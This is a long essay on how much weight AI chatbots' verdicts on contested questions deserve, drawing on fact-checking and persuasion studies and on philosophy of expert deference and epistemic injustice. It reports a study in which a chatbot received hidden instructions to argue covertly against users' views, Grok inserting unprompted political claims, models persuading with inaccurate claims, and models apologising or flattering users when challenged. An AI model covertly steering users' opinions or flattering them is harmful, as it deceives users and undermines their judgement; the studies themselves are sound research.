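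Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, repeated the test on ten open-weight models and concluded that the models mostly erred because they assessed the claim by default, not because they lacked the ability to answer the question asked. Adding an instruction not to check facts raised accuracy on false beliefs from 48% to 81% for "believe", "think" and two similar expressions.

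This result counts against the picture of a model as an echo, since an echo would have agreed with the user. It is also a problem for users, because anyone who describes a dispute has to be able to report a belief without first correcting it. Every statement in the test had a clear answer, however, so the studies don't show how models treat beliefs about abortion.

Retrieval can correct a model's answer when someone else has already checked the claim. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about false claims circulating online and found 39 major errors in five months. Some chatbots gave the right answer days later, often citing Full Fact's articles, while others continued to get it wrong. On a contested question, careful writers will have reached different conclusions, so the answer depends heavily on which of their documents the search selects.

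A model can at least identify questions that the documents don't settle. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on claims about recent news events, using evidence from three days before each event, the day itself or three days after. With only the early evidence, the right response to 3,698 of 4,392 claims was "ambiguous", and the more capable models correctly labelled many of these. Three days after the event, 1,489 claims were still ambiguous. News is an easy case because later events soon settle many of the claims, whereas economists have argued about the minimum wage for decades.

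Reasoning lets a model compare a claim with its evidence instead of with other people's opinions. Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, used 84 false claims, each of which misrepresents a real scientific study. Given the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 marked the claims incorrect 75% of the time, Qwen3-32B 73% and Claude Opus 4.7 45%. GPT-5 followed the human experts' reasoning on only a third of the claims, but the researchers accepted 82% of its separate lines of reasoning as either matching the experts' or soundly based on the study. The 82% should be read with some caution because GPT-5 was one of the three models that judged the reasoning. With brief instructions, GPT-5 marked the claims incorrect only 33% of the time.

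The third premise is therefore too strong. A model that rejects a claim because the cited study contradicts it has done more than count texts. But retrieval and reasoning still need something to work from, such as a finished fact-check or a study with clear findings.

### Models that give different verdicts

Models that learned from much the same web pages often disagree about whether a claim is true, which suggests that training text doesn't fix their answers. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Jordanov (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro with search, and Perplexity's Sonar Pro on 1,000 claims that users had submitted to Lenz, the fact-checking company he runs. Each had to rate every claim "true", "mostly true", "misleading" or "false". All five agreed on 33% of the claims. On 21%, at least one chose "true" while another chose "false".

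The study has no answer key, but the disagreement shows that at least a quarter of the 5,000 verdicts are wrong. Only one label can be correct for each claim, so a quarter would be wrong even if the most common label were always correct.

Some of that disagreement came from the test, whose prompt did not define the labels or allow an explanation. People disagree over such labels too. A revised *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, August 2026) used new claims, five defined labels and newer models, all with search, and asked for reasoning before the verdict. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6-Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sonar Deep Research and Grok 4.5. They still disagreed on 63% of claims, but one answered "true" and another "false" on only 3%, or 11% counting near-opposites such as "true" and "mostly false". Too much changed between the two versions to tell what made the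 difference. The models' confidence ratings would give users little warning of a split, since 76% of answers were rated 9 or 10 out of 10.

Models with similar scores also disagree on questions that have an answer key. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, compared models' answers to two large sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. Pairs of top models, all with accuracy above 60%, gave different answers to between 16% and 38% of the questions. This can happen because two models can each be right on 70% of the questions without being right on the same ones. If their errors were independent, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of the questions.

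These differences can change a study's result. Yang and Wang reanalysed research on how Russian state television reports economic news, using language models instead of people to classify the reports. Classifications from some models reproduced the original finding that the channel tends to credit officials with good news, while those from others suggested that it tends to blame officials for bad news. In a trial of a school literacy programme, grades from all eight models showed a benefit, but its estimated size ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 using human graders.

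Asking several chatbots and following the majority may not get round the problem, because the models aren't fully independent. Five independent models, each right 70% of the time, would give a correct majority about 84% of the time, but real models share training text and sometimes much more. In the May study, the two versions of Gemini 3 Pro, which differed only in whether they could search, agreed on 75% of claims, more than any other pair. Even the panel's unanimous verdicts could include errors that all five models had learned from the same pages.

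### Proofs that no text contained

In mathematics, models have gone well beyond what people had written. In November 2026 Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the limits of algebraic computation that had been open since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson describes both proofs in his post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) and notes that they come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. In May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). Many mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true, so a count of published opinions would have favoured the wrong answer.

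With a proof checker, a model can find a correct proof even if most of its attempts fail, regardless of how many people believe the theorem. Suppose a model finds a correct proof on only 1% of its attempts. A majority vote over its attempts would be useless, but in 500 independent attempts the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, and the checker will identify any correct proof. Developers can also reward attempts that pass, so that later attempts succeed more often.

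A defender of the frequency argument can reply that these questions were never contested in the relevant sense, because mathematicians agreed all along on what would count as a proof and just didn't have one. That is correct, and the argument's conclusion still holds for disputes without such agreement. But the proofs came from models that learned from text, so learning from text can't be what prevents a model from settling the minimum-wage dispute. The obstacle is that the dispute lacks a check both sides would accept.

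### What could take the checker's place

When experts have settled a question, a model's answers can be checked against existing evidence. For global warming, that evidence includes temperature records and the physics of greenhouse gases, and training against it could correct a model even if most of the web said the opposite. People who reject the experts will reject the corrected answer too, but not because of how the model learned.

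New data, such as minimum wage studies published after a model's training, are the closest equivalent to a Lean proof check for questions that experts still dispute. They are much slower and noisier, because the minimum wage rises in few places each year and other things change in those places at the same time. A model could still help by finding an error in an old study that the study's supporters would acknowledge.

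Software can check an argument about abortion for consistency, and a person can check its medical claims. A model might show someone that two of their principles conflict, but it cannot show them which one to give up. Checking answers against human ratings would bring back the frequency problem, because the "correct" answer would depend on who the raters were. Even if there are moral truths and one side is right, a developer would still need a way to recognize that side without assuming the answer.

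### Essentially contested concepts

The obvious way to check an answer in a dispute over a concept is to use an agreed definition. In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that people will never agree on a definition of some concepts, such as democracy, although they are neither confused nor insincere.

Gallie gave seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must be appraisive, meaning that applying it credits something with a valued achievement. The achievement must be complex, people must be able to describe it differently by ranking its parts in different orders, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. Each party must also recognize that others contest its use of the concept. The last two conditions distinguish such a dispute from confusion over words. All parties must trace the concept back to an exemplar whose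 authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly help to sustain or develop what was good in the exemplar.

Democracy fits Gallie's conditions fairly well. Few people use the word neutrally, and free elections, independent courts, a free press and wide participation all have some claim to be part of it. People who rank elections first and people who rank the courts first appeal to much the same history of popular government. Gallie's exemplar condition concerns this kind of shared history, and he also uses it to answer the objection that the two groups are using one word for two concepts. People use "bank" that way, for the side of a river and for a business that lends money, without arguing over which is the true bank.

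One objection to the theory is that long disagreement does not prove that no answer is best. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls distinguished the shared concept of justice from people's various conceptions of it, then argued for one conception over its rivals. A similar argument about democracy might succeed, but until one does, a model that picks a conception of democracy for everyone is taking a side.

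A user might ask a chatbot whether the country described earlier, with competitive elections, packed courts and closed newspapers, is a democracy. If the chatbot says no because the government controls the courts, every factual statement in its reply is true. But a user who understands democracy as competitive elections may conclude that the opposition cannot win, which is false. A flat "yes" could lead another user to think that the courts are independent. The model could avoid both mistakes by saying that the country is a democracy if competitive elections are enough, but not if democracy also requires independent courts. It can settle both of those conditional claims, and the user can see that the remaining question is whether democracy requires independent courts.

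### When the answer depends on the asker

A single answer can also be wrong for some people even when nobody disputes a concept. The philosopher David Kaplan distinguished a sentence's character, its fixed meaning, from its content, what a speaker says with it on a particular occasion. "That is legal here" has the same character everywhere, but its content is about New York law when spoken in New York and California law when spoken in California. People often ask chatbots questions like this without mentioning a place.

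Suppose that 70% of people who ask whether they may record a phone call live where one person's consent is enough, and 30% live where the law requires everyone's. Suppose too that writers on the subject are divided in the same proportions and that each states the local law correctly. Their texts will then split 70 to 30 without a single error. A model that tells everyone "yes" will be wrong for 30% of the people who ask, and neither adding more text of this kind nor removing falsehoods would help. The jury theorem does not apply either, because it assumes one correct answer for all the voters.

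The right answer can also depend on the date, which is why both versions of *Beyond Benchmarks* attached a date to every claim. It often depends on a person's health too. "Is ibuprofen safe?" has one answer for most healthy adults and another for someone in late pregnancy. A chatbot that gives both the first answer is right about ibuprofen in general but has failed to account for the pregnancy.

However, not every difference between users changes the right answer. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* observes that Russian media emphasize who controls territory in the war with Ukraine, whereas Ukrainian media emphasize internationally recognized borders. An occupied town's status is the same whether someone asks about it in Moscow or in Kyiv. If they ask which country the town "belongs to", they could mean control or legal title, so an accurate reply would tell both people who controls the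 town and who has legal title to it. A model that gave each of them the usual answer in their own language would appear to respect context while repeating whatever is most common in that language's text. Retrieval can make this worse. The same paper found that answers in different languages diverged especially when a system drew on state media aimed at foreign audiences.

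## How much weight should a model's verdict carry?

Suppose a user reads in a chatbot's answer that a higher minimum wage will lead to job losses in her town, and she has good grounds to think the model is more reliable than she is on this question. She also has reasons of her own, such as a study she read and what she has seen at work. Philosophers disagree about what she should do with those reasons once she has the model's verdict.

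### Replacing your own reasons

Linda Zagzebski thinks an authority's belief gives me a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p" (2012, quoted in Jäger). This view is called preemption. Zagzebski compares it to stopping at a red light, as Lackey explains in *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (2018). A driver who accepts the law's authority still knows she is in a hurry, but she doesn't weigh the law against that or against the cost of a ticket.

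The main support for preemption is the track-record argument, which Zagzebski adapts from Joseph Raz's work on political authority:

1. The authority is right more often than you are on questions of a certain kind.
2. If you weigh its verdict against your own reasons, you will sometimes side with yourself against it.
3. When you do, you will be right less often than the authority.
4. So you will do best if its verdict replaces your reasons.

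Suppose the authority is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and you are right on 60%, with independent errors. You will disagree on 42% of the questions, and the authority will be right on six out of seven of those. If you always follow it, you will be right 90% of the time. If you keep your own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen at random, your accuracy falls to 80%.

The argument also applies to degrees of confidence. Popowicz's *The Epistemic Authority of Practice* gives the example of an authority who is 78% confident of a claim that you have some reason to doubt. Any weight you give your doubts will lower your confidence below 78%, and the authority was more likely than you to have the right figure.

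Zagzebski also cites experiments in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the task is to predict the next flash. People tend to guess green about 75% of the time, which makes them right on 62.5% of the flashes if their guesses are otherwise random. Rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

### Adding the verdict to your reasons

On the total evidence view, an authority's verdict is a strong reason to weigh alongside your other reasons. Lackey compares experts to witnesses at a trial, where each side may call its own and the jury has to assess all the evidence. She points out that you can always follow an authority without preemption, which would mean replacing your own reasons with the verdict. You could keep all your reasons, treat the verdict as strong enough to outweigh them every time, and be right just as often as if you had replaced them.

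She also thinks that some policies would do better than the rats, such as following the authority unless what it says is highly doubtful. This objection challenges the third premise of the track-record argument, which is its weak point. You will be right less often than the authority if you overrule it at random, but perhaps not if you do so only when you have unusually good evidence. In his own version of the argument, Raz assumes that there is "no other relevant information available".

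Defenders of preemption say that a doctor who gives outrageous advice, such as the instruction to take 4,000 pills, stops being an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can only recognise the advice as outrageous by comparing it with what she already knows, which is what the total evidence view recommends. *Preemptive Authority* answers that sounding outrageous is not enough reason to reject an expert judgement, because some judgements that sound outrageous are true. Jäger lists three other warning signs a layperson can look for, all proposed by the philosopher Thomas Grundmann: other authorities disagree, the expert has made a logical mistake, or the claim has false implications in another field. *Expertise and Authority* (2019) also defends a version of the authority view against Lackey.

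Another dispute concerns evidence the authority may not have. Jan Constantin and Grundmann discuss an astronomer who predicts that a comet will be visible to the naked eye. They accept that a layperson who looks up on a clear night and sees nothing can rely on her own eyes, because the question is no longer in the astronomer's domain. Jäger finds this odd, because by the same reasoning the astronomer would also lose his authority if the layperson saw the comet.

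Among critics of preemption, Lackey thinks it is never appropriate, while Jäger and Katherine Dormandy accept it in some cases, such as when a layperson knows nothing about the subject and the authority is known to be highly reliable. The layperson then has nothing to add to the verdict, so the two views lead to the same belief.

### Lange's conditions for deferring to AI

Lange calls the application of Zagzebski's principle to machines "AI Preemptionism", and argues that three familiar objections to preemption become more serious when the authority is a machine. One is that authorities can overlook something a layperson knows. Users impressed by a system's record may assume it has already considered their reasons, and may find its errors harder to spot than a human expert's.

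Another objection, from Lackey, is that someone raised among white supremacists may sincerely judge the group's leaders to be the best guide to the truth, because the group taught her how to judge. Jäger replies that such leaders are not authorities if an authority must be better placed to know the truth, but that doesn't help a follower who can't tell whether they are. Lange thinks AI could entrench people further, since it can also influence what they read and its answers show no hesitation that might warn them.

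The remaining objection is that preemption makes people stop basing their beliefs on good reasons. A doctor who adopts an AI system's unexplained diagnosis gives up her own reasoning and gets none in return. The objection applies better to software that reads scans than to a chatbot, which will usually give reasons if asked. Those reasons may not be what produced the answer, but the user can at least check them.

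Lange therefore prefers a total evidence view, on which a user should withhold or reconsider deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has been validated.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

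A user who finds none of the four problems accepts the verdict, which makes this closer to preemption than the label suggests. On contested questions, though, at least one of the problems is nearly always present. Economists of similar standing disagree about the minimum wage, and nobody has validated a model's verdicts on whether abortion should be legal. The conditions also don't determine how much weight a verdict keeps after a user stops deferring to it.

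### When the user knows something the model doesn't

Probability theory offers a way to calculate how much weight a model's verdict should carry. Suppose a model says that restaurant employment in a town did not fall after the minimum wage rose, and that it is right on 90% of questions like this. The odds that it is right are then 9 to 1. The user runs the local restaurant association and has payroll records, which the model never saw, showing that many members cut staff. She judges that such records would be 12 times as likely if the model were wrong as if it were right.

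By Bayes' rule, she divides the odds by 12, which gives 0.75 to 1, or about a 43% chance that the model is right. If she let the verdict replace her reasons, she would still be 90% confident in an answer that is more likely wrong than right.

Evidence that supports the model's verdict should also change the odds. If the records were twice as likely if the model were right than if it were wrong, the odds would rise to 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. Jäger reports Dormandy's more general point that a verdict and an independent reason for the same conclusion support it better than the verdict alone.

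The calculation assumes that the model had not already taken the records into account and that 12 is about right. If the model had already used the records, she would be counting them twice. Suppose instead that only struggling restaurants sent in their records, and the correct figure is 3. The odds are then 3 to 1 in the model's favour, and she should not reject its answer. She should side against the model only if her evidence is more than nine times as likely if the model is wrong as it is if the model is right, and people can easily overestimate the strength of what they have seen for themselves. A defender of preemption could reasonably say that many users would do better to follow the model than to attempt the calculation.

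In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) suggests that deferring completely to an adviser's judgement means believing what you expect she would believe if she also had your extra evidence. A user can easily try this with a chatbot by pasting in the records and asking again. It works only if the model responds to the records and not merely to the user's evident disagreement.

### Where would the 90% come from?

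The calculation began with a known success rate, but nobody can compute one for questions like whether minimum wages in general reduce employment, because there is no agreed answer key. If a user thinks a model is equally likely to be right 90% of the time on such questions or only 50% of the time, its verdict has a 70% chance of being right by her estimate, or odds of 7 to 3. Evidence only two and a half times as likely if the verdict is wrong as if it is right would be enough to make her think it is probably wrong. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time and give her opposite answers, their verdicts cancel out.

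In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice cannot use her own opinion of the subject, because she either has none or has no confidence in it. Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence she might use instead: the arguments each expert gives, whether other experts agree, how third parties rate the two experts (including their formal credentials), the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

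A novice can't tell whether much of what an expert argues is true. Goldman calls such statements esoteric. When two experts disagree, the novice can still notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman is more cautious about quick and smooth replies, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. Such replies are even weaker evidence from a chatbot, because the same model can argue fluently for either side.

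Agreement between chatbots can also be weaker evidence than it looks. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own opinion. Chatbots that learned from much the same text have a milder version of this problem. Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that opinions can add weight even when they are not independent. One case that supports him is a follower who checks the guru's claims and repeats only those that pass. So agreement between chatbots would add some weight if each had checked the claim in its own way.

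A model's benchmark scores are roughly equivalent to ratings and credentials, but the scores usually come from questions with known answers. A company's interests may be easier to identify. For example, an AI developer might want people to support particular policies for dealing with the unemployment that AI could cause.

A user may do better to ask a model about the evidence on a contested question than to ask for its verdict. Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, such as whether minimum wages reduce employment, from secondary questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers think of it. Users can check a model's account of which studies found job losses, and how critics responded, against the published papers. The model could therefore build a track record on secondary questions even while the primary one remains unresolved.

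Lackey thinks novices have an easier time if they look for advisers instead of authorities. Even if you can't tell which of two experts is more reliable, you can tell which explains the issues more clearly and which listens better. This is sensible advice for choosing between human experts, but it is less useful for chatbots, which developers train to be clear and attentive whether or not their answers are correct.

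### Moral questions

Deferring to someone else on a moral question seems stranger than deferring on a medical one. Someone who says "abortion is wrong because my doctor told me so" has given a poor reason, even if the doctor is very good at medicine.

One argument against moral deference, which Lackey takes from Sarah McGrath, begins with disagreement. McGrath calls a belief controversial if someone denies it and you have no more reason to think that person is mistaken than that you are. She argues that controversial beliefs do not amount to knowledge, so nobody knows the answers to controversial moral questions. One could reply that an expert needs only a reliable habit of giving true answers, not knowledge, and that one side in the abortion dispute may have this habit. But McGrath also argues that we lack an independent and uncontroversial way to check who is getting moral questions right,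 so reliable moral experts might exist without anyone else being able to identify them.

A separate argument is that people who defer to a model may not understand why its verdict is right. Suppose a landlord returns a tenant's deposit only because a chatbot said keeping it would be unfair. She has done the right thing, but she can't explain why to the tenant, and she may not recognise the next case if it looks a little different.

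The case for moral deference is that people often have good reason to distrust their own judgement. Lackey gives the example of someone who knows that she is bad at recognising sexism and that her colleague is good at it. The impressions she would weigh against her colleague's word may themselves be sexist. Paulina Sliwa argues that more reflection can make things worse, because it gives a biased person the chance to explain away good advice. The landlord has a similar reason to distrust her judgement, since she would gain by keeping the money.

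These examples are persuasive because the people in them share a standard with their adviser. The landlord could test a chatbot on other people's deposit disputes, in which she has no stake, and see whether it judges them as she and most others would. If it did, she would have a reason to trust it over herself when her own money was involved. No such test exists for whether abortion should be legal, because the two sides would disagree about the right answers to the test cases.

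### What models do when users disagree

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) tested how 14 models respond when a user disagrees with their answers. Each model answered 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. The researchers then challenged the answers with prepared phrases of varying strength, from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and collected 32,340 replies.

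The models kept their original claim in 65% of the replies, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. Yet 85% of the replies apologised to the user, praised her or agreed with her. A third of the replies contained an explicit apology, and 59% of those kept the original claim. An apology is therefore a poor sign that a model has changed its answer.

Models were usually right to keep their claims on the factual questions, since about 96% of their first answers were correct. The challenges were also written without regard to the answers and contained no new evidence, so models had little reason to change them. But while GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in 0.8% of replies, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights did so in 40%. When the DeepSeek model abandons a claim, a user could easily take that as confirmation that she was right.

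When users challenged a piece of advice, the models referred them to an outside expert or source in 57% of replies on health and 49% on law, but only about 14% on politics. Alnasser and colleagues suggest this is partly because health and law, unlike politics, have obvious professionals to consult.

Another language model classified the replies, and it agreed with a human annotator on 71% of a sample when deciding what had happened to the claim. Most of the difficulty was in judging how far a claim had been revised, so the figures for softened claims are less certain than the broad split between claims kept and claims dropped. The study also measured only how models react to bare disagreement, so the restaurant owner still doesn't know how they react to payroll records.

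### How far models can move opinion

People do change their minds after talking to a model. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about something unrelated to politics.

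The AI systems moved opinion 8.2 points further than ordinary people and 5.6 points further than the best performers from a persuasion tournament. They also beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points, and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters had helped choose the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and canvassers by about 7 pence.

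The advantage seems to come from volume. AI replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims per conversation predicted most of the variation in persuasiveness.

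Accuracy mattered much less. Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had made things up. This is a problem for both views of deference. The participants received dozens of reasons rather than just a verdict, but they apparently could not separate the good reasons from the bad. A user who tries to weigh all her evidence may give a model extra weight for every claim it adds.

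Most of the change in opinion had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared by the follow-up to that experiment, about four and a half months later.

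In two survey experiments with 19,145 participants, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that single conversations with leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements, although some models were much more persuasive than others.

All these participants had agreed to a conversation in which somebody would try to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 American voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject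 came up naturally. The other participants used an unmodified version, and at the end some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion shifted answers by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance, and the open conversation shifted them by about 21 points.

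The effect was small partly because the chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users in the group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. But the effect was small even among users who did receive the arguments, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and a passing mention has much less effect than a conversation devoted to the subject.

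Users in the group with hidden instructions also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it. Velez and colleagues note that a determined company could be less restrained than they were, or could train a model to be more persuasive. On the other hand, they chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change and paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week.

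Neither experiment measured how a verdict affects a user who asked for one. A person who asks whether basic income is a good idea has chosen the subject, so the model doesn't need a chance to raise it. But a short answer to her question contains far fewer claims than a 14-minute conversation, and an ordinary chatbot has no instruction to change her mind. The effect may well lie between the two results.

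### Many people, few systems

Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different adviser the same yes-or-no question, and the advisers are independent and right 90% of the time. About 100 people will get the wrong answer, and the majority will almost always be right. If they all ask one system with the same success rate and get the same answer, everyone will be misled 10% of the time and no one otherwise. The average number of people misled is 100 in both cases, but if the question is how to vote, the group relying on one system will choose wrongly 10% of the time.

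A shared error is also harder to notice. When 900 people believe one thing and 100 another, they have a reason to compare their evidence. When all 1,000 get the same answer from one model, their agreement looks like confirmation, although it is no better evidence than that single answer. Current chatbots fall between these extremes because different models often give different answers. Random sampling can also make one model give different users different answers, but that disagreement adds no new evidence.

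The choice between preemption and the total evidence view therefore affects more than the individual. If restaurant owners let a model's verdict replace what they know from their payrolls, they have less reason to mention those records, and the people who study the question may never see them. Lackey warns that someone who has relied entirely on an authority may be left with very little evidence if she later has to reject it. If most of a town has relied on the same system, few people there may be able to say what the evidence was.

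Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that models transmit information whose basis people established in advance, and that relying on it gives people less incentive to understand why it is true. The recent AI proofs in mathematics don't fit the first claim, but the worry about incentives remains, and it grows as models improve because users have less reason to check a more reliable model.

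Reliance on a few systems also gives power to the companies that run them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could decide which positions its models will argue for, even if everyone has equal access to them. Velez and colleagues recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed quickly, but a subtler change would be harder to spot, and a shift of 1 percentage point could decide a close election if it was real and reached enough voters. Companies may have few chances to exert such influence at present, since only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026 were about elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

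A few large systems are at least easier to inspect than thousands of separate advisers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers become more political, since even hidden persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Such an audit could show that a chatbot's answers on basic income had changed in October, but the auditors would need another standard to judge whether the September answers had been fair.

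## How much should it matter who makes an argument?

When a chatbot answers a question about the minimum wage, it draws on what employers' groups, unions and economists have written, and it often has to indicate whose case is stronger. Some users ask directly how reliable a source is. A model can be unfair to the people behind the arguments by discounting a good argument because of who made it, or accepting a weak one for the same reason. Ignoring names would prevent both errors, but it would throw away information that a careful reader would use.

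### Injustice to a speaker

The philosopher Miranda Fricker calls the unfair discounting of a speaker testimonial injustice. *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018) quotes her definition, under which a speaker suffers this injustice if and only if a hearer's "identity prejudice" leaves her with a "credibility deficit". A deficit means less credibility than the evidence supports, so it is not an injustice to disbelieve a known liar. In *Forum on Miranda Fricker's Epistemic Injustice*, Fricker (2008) gives the example of a jury that does not believe a man because of the colour of his skin. The jury may miss the truth, and it also wrongs the man as someone who knows something.

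Fricker (2007), in *Testimonial Injustice*, also describes the opposite error, a credibility excess, which a speaker might get from having the right accent. But she accepts that hearers need stereotypes as rules of thumb for judging speakers quickly, and that these may be proper or misleading. Someone who trusts a nurse's advice on dressing a wound, for example, relies on a proper stereotype about nurses.

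Hermeneutical injustice happens earlier, when a person is still trying to make sense of an experience. Society lacks the concepts she needs because her group has had too little power to help shape the shared ones. Fricker describes a gay man who cannot properly understand his own desires because his society treats homosexuality as perverse or shameful. A model trained on that society's books would probably lack the same concepts, and hiding the man's name would not supply them. Fricker's remedy is for the hearer to allow for the speaker's disadvantage by considering who is speaking and why the account sounds unclear.

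### "A person from China"

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether four models (OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) discount speakers in this way. Each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as lockdowns, healthcare systems and the war in Ukraine. All four then rated how far they agreed with each of the 4,800 statements under ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 ratings. The prompt either named no author or attributed the statement to "a person", a person from France, China or the United States, an unspecified language model, or one of the four models.

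When no author was named, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of rater and writer. It fell in all four models when the prompt attributed the same statements to "a person from China". It fell most in DeepSeek Reasoner, itself a Chinese model, by about 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics. On international politics, Grok 2's ratings fell by 14 points, Mistral's by 4.5 (which could have been chance) and o3-mini's by 2.6.

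Individual cases were more extreme. DeepSeek scored a statement in favour of Taiwan's sovereignty at 85% when the author was described as "a person" and 0% when the author was described as "a person from China". Its reasoning text included the observation that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China Principle, the position that Taiwan is part of China. The same change lowered its score for a defence of press freedom from 95% to 20%.

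A general bias against Chinese people would not explain these results well. The researchers found no visible drop in agreement on environmental topics, and on the war in Gaza DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements it was told came from a Chinese person. Attributing a statement to an American could also lower agreement. Grok 2 rated its agreement with a case for universal public healthcare at 95% when the case was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from the USA", explaining that the proposal did not match the American system. Germani and Spitale suggest that the models take a shortcut by inferring what someone from the stated country would be expected to think, then judging the statement from that standpoint. They also say that training models to sound politically sensitive could have produced the pattern.

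Whether this is testimonial injustice depends partly on whether a system without beliefs can be prejudiced. On Fricker's account, a stereotype can operate without anyone consciously accepting it. *Evolving concepts of epistemic injustice* (Fricker 2017) describes the people it concerns as "ingenuously" downgraded, so the hearer need not intend any harm. Luzzi lists revisions of her theory, including two that fit a language model more easily because one explains the injustice by domination and the other requires no prejudice.

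The shortcut would be a mistake even if the stereotype behind it were accurate. Most people from a country may well share its government's view on a question, but someone who has just argued the opposite has shown that she does not. Marking her down for her nationality treats the government's opinion as hers. The experiment harmed no real speakers, since models had written all the statements, but a Chinese critic of censorship would be harmed if a chatbot assessed her article this way.

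### Two arguments under two names

Michele Loi, a philosopher, found a related pattern in party politics. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) describes 26 automated conversations in which an auditing program asked Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4o to rate the strength of an argument from 0 to 1, usually seven times under different names. In two of these conversations, Sonnet 4 counted a politician's surprising position against one argument and in favour of another. It rated an argument for keeping Germany's debt brake, a constitutional limit on government borrowing, 0.65 with no name and 0.60 under Saskia Esken, co-chair of the centre-left SPD, and wrote that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual stance. It rated the case for loosening the brake 0.65 with no name and 0.75 under Christian Lindner, a former finance minister from the pro-business FDP, and wrote that the economic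 pressure must be severe if it had overcome his ideology.

In eight conversations, the rating was the same under every name. In almost all of them, the ratings came one after another, so earlier answers could affect later ones. Loi has withdrawn the effect sizes he first calculated.

His preregistered study, *The Argument and the Letterhead* (2026), followed a plan he had registered in advance. He gave six American, German and Swiss texts to models under paired sources and collected 2,976 usable ratings from five chat systems and one evaluator with its own rubric. Two of the sources were CODEPINK, an American anti-war organisation, and College Republicans, a student group. On OpenAI's Sol, two of the texts received these average scores:

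| Argument | Under CODEPINK | Under College Republicans | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 | −0.280 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 | +0.021 |

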